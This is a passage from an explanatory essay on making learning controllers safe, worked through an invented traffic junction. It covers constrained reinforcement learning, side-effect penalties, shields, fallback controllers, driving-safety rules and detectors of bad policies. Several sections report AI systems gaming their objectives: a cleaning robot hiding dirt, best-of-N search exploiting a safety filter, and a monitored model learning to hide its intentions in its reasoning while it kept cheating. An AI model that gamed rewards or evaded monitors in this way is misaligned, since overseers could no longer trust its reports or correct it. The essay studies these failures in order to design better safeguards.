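Judgements like these are easier to make afterwards. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think it was more predictable than people who don't. Investigations add to the problem because investigators start from a harm and search the files for warnings about it, but seldom count the warnings that no harm followed. If Uber's engineers had raised five hundred similarly serious concerns, missing the one that mattered would be a different kind of failure from ignoring the only one they raised.

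## Can the objective be written so that safety cannot be traded away?

The controller at the invented junction shortens pedestrians' crossing time whenever the time it saves is worth more than the penalty for the extra crashes. A larger penalty makes this less likely, but a busy enough road can still outweigh it. Designers can instead set a constraint, a limit that the system must respect however much its score would gain from breaking it. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system tries to

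maximise expected reward, subject to expected harm ≤ d,

where d is the limit. For the junction, the reward could be the value of the time saved, and d could be 2.0 injury crashes a year, the rate under the old timings.

### How a limit becomes a price

A learning system doesn't know in advance which policies meet the limit. Researchers therefore usually turn the limit into a penalty and let an algorithm adjust its size. The system maximises

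expected reward − λ × (expected harm − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, works as a price on harm. *Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of controllers for machines such as drones, gives this rule for updating it:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured harm − d).

The rule raises λ, the penalty weight on harm, while harm is above the limit and lowers it while harm is below the limit. It keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

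Suppose the price at the junction starts at $50,000 a crash. The shorter crossing time saves $40,556 a year and adds 0.4 crashes, which cost $20,000 at that price, so the controller adopts it. Crashes are now 0.4 a year over the limit, so with a step size of $25,000, each update raises the price by $10,000. After six updates the price is $110,000, which is above the break-even price of about $101,400, so the controller goes back to the longer crossing time. Crashes return to 2.0 a year and the price stops rising.

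With the multiplier, nobody had to guess the right penalty. At the federal value of time, the break-even price is about $168,000, so a fixed penalty of $110,000 would fail, but the multiplier would keep rising for another six updates.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes the same pattern in training. At first the controller followed the demand for power closely and broke its temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it learned to stay within the limits and to follow demand when it could do so without breaking them. Controllers trained with small fixed penalties broke the limits more often.

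A limit does not discourage harm below it. If the city set the limit at 2.2 crashes, the controller could use the shorter crossing time on half the days. That would save time worth $20,278 a year but cause 0.2 extra crashes, which cost society $40,000. The city would lose about $19,700 a year even though the controller stayed within the limit, so the designer also needs to include a sensible crash penalty in the reward.

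A limit can also be too strict. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which concerns self-driving cars, explains that the ideal multiplier is zero when the limit makes no difference, finite when the system is right at the limit, and infinite when nothing can satisfy it. If no timing plan could bring the junction below 1.5 crashes a year, the multiplier would keep rising under a limit of 1.5, and the controller would eventually accept any delay to prevent a tiny fraction of a crash.

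### How a system can obey its limit and still do harm

Limiting harm requires measuring it. Suppose the designer limits hard braking to its old level instead of limiting crashes. The shorter crossing time reduces hard braking, so the controller stays well within the limit and the multiplier falls to zero. Harm then has no weight in the objective, even as injuries rise by a fifth.

Counting real crashes avoids that mistake but makes the price erratic. Even with the longer crossing time, the junction has a 14 percent chance of going a year without an injury crash. If the price changed once a year, one such year would cut it from $110,000 to $60,000, and the controller would shorten the crossing time again. A smaller step size would steady the price but make it slower to respond to real danger.

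A count also treats all crashes alike. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test tasks for constrained learning systems, includes constraints that assign the same fixed value to any collision with a solid obstacle. Under such a limit, a controller could cause deaths instead of minor injuries and still comply.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that constrained learning only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. That seems slightly too harsh, because a city may find it easier to agree on a maximum number of crashes than on how much weight to give each one. But a system can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. The junction's controller could respect its crash limit and still push a queue into the street beside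 the school.

An overall limit can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose 1.5 of the 2.0 crashes a year injure people in vehicles and 0.5 injure pedestrians. A new timing plan that changed both figures to 1.0 would double the crashes that injure pedestrians without changing the total. Totals over time have a similar problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a system can break a limit at particular moments while its total stays within bounds.

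Researchers have tried to fix the problem by giving each situation its own multiplier. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes this method for self-driving cars. A city could likewise set a separate limit for pedestrians, but it would then have even fewer crashes to learn from. By the test used earlier for the junction, the city would need about 16 years to detect a rise from 0.5 to 1.0 pedestrian crashes a year, compared with about four years to detect a doubling of all injury crashes.

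Finally, the system may break the limit while it learns. If each of the six price updates at the junction took a year, the controller would cause about 2.4 extra injury crashes before it learned to stay within the limit. Designers can avoid this by training in a simulator, but then the limit holds on the street only if the simulator is accurate.

Training doesn't always make a controller comply either. In *Learning When to Act*, a controller for a simulated four-propeller drone broke its safety limits at a rate of 35 percent, which rose to 59 percent in the final version. On a pole-balancing task, the best version of the controller hardly ever broke them. The multiplier only discourages violations, and these results suggest that its effectiveness depends heavily on the machine.

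### When a system exploits the safety measure

A measure of harm is itself a proxy, and a system can exploit it much as it can exploit a reward. For example, Osei (2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The robot moved around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward depended on how many squares looked clean to a cheap sensor. The trained robot hid two pieces of dirt and put none in the bin.

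Osei then added a penalty of 2 points for hiding a piece of dirt or for still holding one at the end. The new robot hid nothing and put two pieces in the bin. But it was still holding a third at the end, so the penalty stopped only one of the two exploits. Discounting may explain this. The robot earned 1 point as soon as it picked up dirt, and at a discount of 5 percent per step, a 2-point penalty 14 steps away counts for less than 1 point.

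The penalty worked as well as it did partly because Osei already knew which tricks to penalise. The new robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 rounds instead of 500, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Osei tested only one layout of the grid.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines what happens when the limit depends on a learned safety filter. A language model writes N answers to a question, the filter rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and a program returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. The paper uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

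Suppose 1 percent of all answers are unsafe, get past the filter and outscore every safe answer. The program returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws at least one of these, which has a probability of

1 − 0.99^N.

That is about 63 percent for 100 answers and over 99 percent for 500. Wachi and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the filter's average error is arbitrarily small, because the search finds the rare cases where the filter is wrong and the reward is high.

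Their experiments used toy problems and language models, not traffic controllers, but the same concern should apply to a city that searched thousands of timing plans for the fastest one that a crash predictor rated safe. Plans that shorten pedestrian crossing times reduce vehicle delay the most, so the search would tend to choose any that the predictor wrongly rated safe, and a more thorough search would make the choice worse.

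### Penalties for side effects

A constraint covers only harms that somebody thought to list. Penalties for side effects are an attempt to avoid this by discouraging large changes in general. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises a system for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline, such as the system doing nothing:

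penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(actual, x)).

Here R measures how easily the world can reach state x from the baseline state or the actual one. It ranges from 0, if the world can never reach x, to 1, if it can do so immediately.

As a simplified example, suppose a pedestrian can be waiting at the kerb, safely across or permanently injured, and R is 1 for any state that is still possible and 0 otherwise. Under the old timings she gets across, and all three states remain possible because she could later wait to cross again or be injured. If the new timings lead to an injury, she can never return to the other two states, and the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or two-thirds. A driver who waits an extra 20 seconds loses no options, so the penalty is zero. The calculation distinguishes a permanent loss from a temporary one, although nobody specified that injuries are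 bad.

Safety can still be traded away, however. The shorter crossing time adds 0.4 injuries a year, so the expected penalty is about 0.27. This penalty outweighs the $40,556 of saved time only if the designer values each unit of penalty at more than about $152,000. If the junction has detectors only for vehicles, the controller's model of the world contains no pedestrians, so injuring one causes no change that the controller can penalise.

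In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the system some extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

penalty = average over extra goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|,

where Q_i is the score the system could still expect to achieve on goal i.

For the junction, the extra goals might be to get pedestrians across and to clear the side street. Suppose shortening the crossing time lowers the achievable score on the pedestrian goal from 10 to 6 and raises the side-street score from 8 to 9. The average size of the change is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. If the shorter time adds 4 points to the main score and the penalty has a weight of 2, the total is 4 − 5 = −1 and the controller leaves the crossing time unchanged. With a weight of 1, the total is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the controller shortens it.

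Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated extra goals made agents behave cautiously in small grid worlds, so the method may help designers who don't know what they have left out of the objective. But the penalty also applies to improvements, as the side-street score shows. A traffic light also has no obvious way of doing nothing, because a light that never changes keeps some people waiting at red indefinitely. The city could use its old timings as the baseline, but the penalty would then discourage the controller from removing any danger in them.

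### Treating the written reward as evidence

A careful employee who receives an odd instruction may ask what the manager was trying to achieve. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies a similar idea to rewards. The system treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true one:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

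The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they had in mind. A possible true reward is therefore more likely if the written reward would have produced good results in that setting, as measured by that possible true reward.

Suppose a designer tests the reward "minimise vehicle delay" in a simulator without pedestrians. The true reward might count only delay, or it might also count each pedestrian injury as a $200,000 cost. The written reward works equally well in the simulator under both possibilities, so a system that initially assigned them equal probability still does.

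At the real junction, shortening the crossing time gains $40,556 if only delay matters. If injuries matter too, and all the extra crashes involve pedestrians, it loses $39,444. A system that maximised the average of the two would shorten the time, for an average gain of $556, while one that planned for the worse possibility would leave it unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with this kind of cautious planning, and their simulated agent avoided lava that had not appeared on the designer's maps.

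The method helps most when the simulator left out the hazard, so the designer never saw it. If the simulator did include pedestrians and the designer still wrote a reward for delay alone, the system would treat that reward as evidence that injuries don't matter. Suppose a designer who cared only about delay would write that reward 90 percent of the time, and one who cared about injuries would write it 10 percent of the time. If the system started out treating both kinds of designer as equally likely, it would then assign a 90 percent probability that only delay matters.

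The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited suggest that real designers may have made a mistake. The system also needs a list of possible true rewards, and if none of them includes pedestrians, the written reward can't make the system account for pedestrians.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues instead accept that the reward is a flawed proxy. They discourage the system from straying too far from a policy that people already trust, because the proxy is most reliable near that policy.

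As before, D measures how far behaviour has moved from the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. If proxy reward is in standard deviations, the system maximises

gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √D.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a positive result guarantees an improvement in the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.9, which makes √(1 − r²) about 0.44. A policy that gains 0.6 with D = 1 scores about 0.16, so it must be better than the trusted policy. A more extreme policy that gains 2 with D = 25 scores about −0.18. The system selects the modest policy, even though the extreme one has a much higher proxy reward. The extreme policy might be better in reality, but the method gives up that possibility in exchange for the guarantee.

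Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the simulated highway merge, where self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the ramp. The trusted policy was a standard model of human driving. The true reward was the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, so scores closer to zero are better.

| How the cars learned | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 |
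| Average speed only | −57.38 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.33 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

The best result in the table from training on the flawed reward achieved about 84 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. What the penalty covered mattered more in the diabetes simulator. Giving slightly too little insulin at each step looks almost normal, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising only unusual actions left patients no better off than the trusted policy did, while penalising unusual situations as well made them much healthier.

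These figures are medians of five runs with the penalty weight that worked best. Laidlaw and colleagues could identify that weight because they knew the true reward, which a city would not know. One version of the method also had a good median in the traffic simulator, but its results varied so widely that at least one run must have failed badly. In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, policies trained this way could still stray into unfamiliar situations.

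The traffic task measured commute time, not crashes, so it does not directly test whether the method protects people. The method should help if the trusted policy is safe. A controller that stayed close to well-tested signal timings would be unlikely to halve the time pedestrians have to cross, but it would also be slow to lengthen a crossing time that had always been too short.

Wachi and colleagues similarly concluded that keeping the final choice close to ordinary answers limits how far the search can exploit a safety filter's mistakes, but does not remove those mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of the answers that pass a filter are unsafe. If the final choice stays close enough to ordinary answers that D is 1, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most about 11 percent, however many answers the program compares.

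### What researchers have achieved with traffic signals

Few of these ideas have been applied to traffic signals in their pure form. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) uses a Lagrangian method, but its three constraints concern green times and skipped signals, and none limits crashes.

In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) built safety rules from a federal signal manual into controllers that learn. One rule forbids left turns through gaps in oncoming traffic when that traffic is faster than 45 mph. They used SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, to model an invented junction and a real one in Cologne. Simulated drivers rarely crash, so the researchers made some of them ignore vehicles already in the junction. This table gives averages over ten runs at the invented junction.

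| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to reduce delay only | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight, rules added to the training error | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight, rules correct unsafe choices | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight, penalty in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Weighted reward for safety and delay | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Separate estimates for safety and delay, combined | 25.47 | 7.3 |
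| Fixed timings | 27.38 | 7.0 |

The controller that learned to reduce only delay had three and a half times as many collisions as fixed timings. In their other tests, Du and colleagues also found more collisions than under fixed timings. This result is closer to the invented junction than the highway merge was, because a learning system traded safety for speed and the researchers counted collisions. But they counted only collisions between vehicles, and they had made the drivers unusually reckless. The older adaptive systems on real roads show no general rise in crashes.

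The version with a penalty in the reward had no collisions in the ten runs, but its delays were 56 percent longer than those of the delay-only controller. They were still 39 percent shorter than under fixed timings. A city replacing fixed-time lights could therefore improve safety and reduce delays, though it would reduce delays less than it could with the delay-only controller.

The weights still matter. Adding the rules to the training error gave shorter delays and more collisions than putting a penalty in the reward. Du and colleagues also found that the weighted-reward controller did well in some settings and poorly in others. So zero collisions in one simulated setting doesn't show that the penalty is large enough for every junction.

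*Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement* (Mirbakhsh and Azizi, 2024) reports a much smaller loss of efficiency with a controller that learns from a weighted reward for safety, waiting time and carbon emissions. Mirbakhsh and Azizi tested it in SUMO on a model of one junction in Changsha, China, during the morning peak. Compared with a controller that learned only to reduce waiting, it had over 16 percent fewer traffic conflicts and 0.64 percent more waiting. In the heaviest traffic, it had 18 percent fewer conflicts and 14 percent less waiting.

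These results suggest that the trade-off can be small or even disappear on a busy road, but they depend on how Mirbakhsh and Azizi measured safety. They counted a conflict when a vehicle was less than three seconds from hitting the one in front, which leaves out pedestrians and the kind of crossing conflict that rose in the Park City simulation. The lights in Changsha gave left turns their own signal, which should prevent many crossing conflicts between vehicles. Mirbakhsh and Azizi don't report how much results varied between runs, and 0.64 percent may be due to chance.

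Neither study included pedestrians, but *DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did. It trained one system to place crosswalks and another to run the signals. The simulation, run in SUMO, covered a 750-metre street on an American university campus, with 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour. Compared with fixed timings, the learned signals cut the average wait from 5.95 to 1.26 seconds for pedestrians and from 28.37 to 9.85 seconds for vehicles.

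The reward penalises long waits very heavily. Compared with a simpler reward, it shortened the longest waits by 32 percent for vehicles and 18 percent for pedestrians. Total waiting also fell, so protecting the people who waited longest did not make the average worse. The fixed timings were easy to beat, though, because they held each green for 90 seconds at a junction where a vehicle arrived only about every 18 seconds.

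"DeCoR" shows that a learning controller can help drivers without making pedestrians wait longer. It can't show whether improving safety reduces efficiency, because the reward measures only waiting. Poudel and colleagues report no conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles in the simulation, but they did not model injury risk or people who ignore signals.

They also don't describe a minimum crossing time for the learned signals, though their fixed timings include one. At each crosswalk away from the junction, the fixed timings give pedestrians 7 seconds to start walking and another 9 to finish, based on a 32-foot crosswalk and a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second.

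A minimum like this is also a constraint, but it limits what the controller may do instead of how many people get hurt. It needs no crash records or multiplier, it can apply from the first day of training, and engineers can check it with a stopwatch. But it covers only one danger, and it may be too short for some people. A person who walks at 2.5 feet per second and starts at the end of the 7 seconds would be nearly 10 feet from the kerb when the time ran out. Giving that person enough time would add about 4 seconds to each 62-second cycle.

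## Can an automatic safeguard stop the harm as it happens?

A minimum crossing time protects pedestrians only if the lights keep to it, and a faulty switch or a bad software update could cut that time short. To guard against this, American traffic lights have for decades had a runtime safeguard, a separate mechanism that checks or overrides a system's actions while it operates.

### The monitor in the signal cabinet

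The controller that times the traffic lights sends low-voltage commands to a set of switches, which feed 120 volts to the red, yellow, green and walk signals. A separate device, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage on the wires leading out to the signals. If it finds power on two greens that should never appear together, it overrides the controller and sets the whole junction flashing. The Mid-America Regional Council (2023), a planning agency for the Kansas City area, says all signalised junctions have a conflict monitor.

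The U.S. Access Board's *Interfacing Accessible Pedestrian Signals (APS) with Traffic Signal Control Equipment* describes the device as "really a voltage monitor". It measures the voltage that reaches the lamps rather than the controller's commands, so it can catch a stuck switch or crossed wires as well as a software error. It also has no information about delay, so a saving in travel time can't affect its decision.

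Monitors check some timings too. EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* describes a model that reacts if a yellow light lasts less than 2.7 seconds. Newer designs, such as the one in Econolite's *MMU2-16E Datasheet* (2019), also react if too little time passes between the end of one green or walk signal and the start of the next green. A modern monitor should stop the controller at the invented junction if it cut the clearance time to almost nothing, but would not react to a half-second cut that stayed above the monitor's minimum.

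### Dangers that the monitor cannot detect

The monitor cannot detect whether someone is still crossing. An older edition of the national signal manual, quoted in guidance from NYMTC, a New York transport planning body, recommends enough crossing time for a person walking at 3.5 feet per second. A study for UDOT, Utah's transport department, supports assuming a faster 4.0 feet per second at most junctions, with separate judgement where many pedestrians are elderly or disabled.

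On a 60-foot road timed at Utah's speed, the slow walker from the earlier crosswalk example would still be 15 feet from the other side when the time ran out, even with the 3-second minimum buffer the Federal Highway Administration requires. Every signal would be working as intended, so the monitor would do nothing.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) describes a subtler danger called the yellow trap. A driver is waiting in the junction to turn left through oncoming traffic when her light turns yellow but the oncoming drivers' light stays green. She assumes that they also have a yellow light and are about to stop, so she turns in front of them. The signals have not shown conflicting greens. A controller that could freely reorder its green lights to reduce delay might produce this sequence.

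Engineers can prevent the yellow trap by restricting the order of the lights or changing the left-turn signal. A patent first filed in 2013, *Systems and Methods for Detecting Yellow Trap Sequences*, describes a monitor that would detect it. So a monitor can detect a new danger only after someone has described that danger precisely enough to program the monitor to recognize it.

A traffic signal can mislead drivers even when its voltages are correct. Jefferson County, Colorado, warns residents that strong winds or crashes occasionally twist a signal so that the wrong drivers see it.

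### How a shield blocks unsafe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a general way to build a safeguard for a learning system. Designers write a rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of the system's surroundings. A computer uses these to work out in advance which actions are safe in each situation, and a program called a shield blocks the others.

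The calculation has to account for what happens after each action. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must not overflow, and its valve has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres flow in each second and perhaps nothing flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank still has room.

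The same method works for the invented junction. Suppose the rule is that cars must not get a green light across the crosswalk while a pedestrian could still be on it. In the model, people may step off the kerb at any time during a 7-second walk signal, and the slowest person takes 13 seconds to cross. Cars on the main road get their green light at second 60 of every cycle, to coordinate with the lights at neighbouring junctions.

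Someone could therefore still be in the road until 20 seconds after the walk signal starts. Working backwards from second 60, the computer finds that the walk signal is safe only if it starts by second 40. At second 30, the controller may start the signal or wait. If it tries to start the signal at second 45, the shield overrides it and makes it wait, even though the cars still have a red light and nobody is in danger yet.

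A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the controller chooses. Replacing actions also works with a controller that has finished training. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that engineers can treat such a controller as a black box and still enforce the safety rule.

The shield interferes as little as possible, so the controller can minimise delay in any way the rule allows, including never showing the walk signal. The city would therefore need a second rule, such as requiring a walk signal within 90 seconds of someone pressing the button.

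In one simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car had to learn to drive round a block without hitting the walls. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of the experiment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a small grid world with pools of lava. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

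Pedestrians and other drivers move, unlike walls and lava. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) points out that shields for cars depend on accurate predictions of how other traffic will move. The mathematical guarantee covers only events that the shield's model allows. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues counts any other event as a win for the shield. If the model rules out an 18-second crossing and a pedestrian takes that long, the guarantee at the junction still holds on paper, but cars may get a green light while that person is in the road.

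The city would also have to keep the shield on after training. In one version of the method, when the shield replaces an unsafe action, the controller receives the reward the replacement earned, so training doesn't discourage it from proposing unsafe actions. This does no harm while the shield corrects them, but if an engineer later switched the shield off, the controller might never have learned to avoid danger.

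A shield can also enforce a rule about efficiency. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes traffic-light shields that kept traffic moving in simulated road networks after a highway accident pushed cars onto smaller roads. Such a shield might override a controller that was holding cars back to protect pedestrians, if the shield's rule didn't account for them.

### Handing control to a simpler system

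A safeguard can take control away from the AI system altogether instead of correcting single actions. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller normally operates the machine. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a switch hands control to it while it can still return the machine to a safe state.

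Flashing lights at a junction are a crude automatic fallback. If a learned controller misbehaves, a fixed timing plan with long crossing times would be a better one, because pedestrians would keep their walk signal. Crossed wires would still require flashing lights, since no timing plan can make crossed wires safe.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers recovery policies, which learn to take over when the system is likely to enter an unsafe state. They are most useful when it is easier to recognise danger than to find the best action. But engineers can't verify a learned fallback as easily as a simple one, and ease of verification was the main reason for having a fallback.

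Good field evidence supports automatic takeover in one demanding setting. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground and pulls up if the pilot doesn't. It waits until almost the last moment so that it won't interfere with deliberate low flying. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. However, the ground is an unusually easy hazard to specify because it doesn't move and has already been mapped.

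### What counts as a safe distance between two cars

A safeguard for self-driving cars can't rely on a map of the hazards. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that software can check. All three worked for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

Functional safety is about broken hardware and software bugs, while nominal safety is about whether a car in perfect working order makes safe decisions. A conflict monitor mostly provides functional safety, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to provide nominal safety.

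One RSS rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. The minimum safe distance is then

v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

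Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The table shows how this distance changes with the braking assumptions. The traffic figures assume that each car is 5 metres long and follows at exactly the safe distance.

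| Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | about 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65.4 m | about 1,020 |

Raising the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² lets the lane carry about 68 percent more cars. The shorter following distance is safe if the car can brake that hard. If worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s², it will hit the stopped car in front at about 27 mph, even though it kept the required distance. A company that wanted faster traffic could assume better brakes, without changing the car's objective or breaking the safety rule.

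Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They wanted rules that would not produce drivers so defensive that they block traffic, and note that assuming the front car could stop instantly would make normal traffic impossible. They argue that regulators should set the values. That seems right, because people can dispute published values, as they can official crash prices. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

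A proof can't establish whether an automatic safeguard will stop harm as it happens. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that cars following the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules avoid collisions along their direction of travel. The proof assumes the cars' response times and braking, so it can't show that a car on a real road will match them. The project also tested its code in a simulator, using monitors to measure how well the simulated cars agreed with the model.

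### Detecting a bad policy from its behaviour

Conflict monitors, shields and RSS depend on somebody describing the danger first. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without such a description. They measured how much a new policy's behavior differed from that of a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable.

At regular intervals in a simulated run, the detector compares the probabilities with which the two policies would choose each action. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which in the version used here runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. Suppose a trusted policy has a 90 percent chance of moving a car forward and a 10 percent chance of waiting. A new policy with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent is at a distance of about 0.01, and one with probabilities of 10 and 90 percent is at 0.4.

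The detector then turns all the distances in a run into a single score. Pan and colleagues tried the average distance and the range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest distances. They also tried the average of another measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The detectors were judged by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100 percent, and guessing gets 50 percent on average. For the merging cars rewarded for average speed, 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies make 112 pairs. An AUROC of 55.4 percent means the detector ranked 62 of those pairs correctly, compared with an average of 56 for guessing.

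| Task | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, average speed | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

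Each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task, and none was best on every task. An engineer who did not know what kind of flaw to expect could easily have picked the wrong detector. The results are also imprecise, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

The choice of score can affect which policy looks dangerous. In an invented example, a dangerous policy is measured 27 times in one run, and its distance from the trusted policy is 0.4 at three moments and 0.01 at the rest. Its average distance is about 0.05, so a harmless policy with a steady distance of 0.06 would look more suspicious. Using the range instead ranks these two policies correctly, but it would miss a policy that behaved wrongly all the time. Both scores measure difference rather than harm, so a policy much better than the trusted one could also set off an alarm.

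Later detectors for language models can also read the reasoning that many of these models write out. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model could catch much more cheating on programming tasks by reading this reasoning than by looking only at actions. But with enough training to satisfy this monitor, the monitored model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Pan and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a policy trained against a detector might learn to evade it. A signal controller usually writes no reasoning, so engineers could examine only its actions.

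### False alarms and switched-off safeguards

Even an accurate safeguard can produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose a safeguard checks 1,000 walk signals a day at the invented junction, and 1 in 100,000 would leave someone in the road when the cars start to move. If it catches 99 percent of the dangerous cases and wrongly reacts to 0.1 percent of the others, then each year it will catch three or four real dangers and raise about 365 false alarms.

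Whether the city could tolerate that depends on what happens after an alarm. If the safeguard holds ten waiting cars at a red light for another 4 seconds, a year of false alarms adds about four vehicle-hours of delay, worth roughly $135 at the federal value of time. If it switches the signals to flashing until a technician arrives, as a conflict monitor does, it will do so about once a day, and engineers would probably disconnect it within a week.

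People have switched off safeguards because of false alarms. In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill while approaching Guam, and more than 220 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately restricted a system that warns controllers about aircraft flying too low, because the system raised too many false alarms. The board listed this restriction among the contributing factors. Uber's delay before emergency braking was also meant to limit the effects of false alarms.

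Drivers tolerate some safeguards more than others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked nearly 1,000 cars at American dealerships and found that drivers had left front-crash prevention on in more than nine out of ten, but lane-keeping systems on in only about half.

Safeguards that stay on can help a great deal. Jessica Cicchino of the same institute estimated in 2022 that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. She found no clear benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Turning cars cause much of the danger to pedestrians at junctions, so the average may overstate the protection there.

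### When stopping is itself dangerous

Many safeguards respond to trouble by stopping the system, on the assumption that stopping is safe. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, recommends flashing red lights in every direction after a malfunction, so every driver has to stop before crossing. This is much safer than two conflicting greens, but pedestrians lose their walk signal and have to judge for themselves when to step out. FDOT, Florida's transport department, allows a conflict monitor to start the flashing at any time, so a driver with a green light may suddenly face a flashing red one.

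In other places, stopping can be fatal. In 1972, fire broke out on a Japanese express train in the Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew stopped the train, as the rules required, and 30 people died. Japan's national railway later changed its rules to have crews drive burning trains out of tunnels. Cruise's cars had the opposite problem, because their safety manoeuvre could move a car that should have stayed still. The 2010 pause in futures trading was an easier case, because traders could wait five seconds without physical danger.

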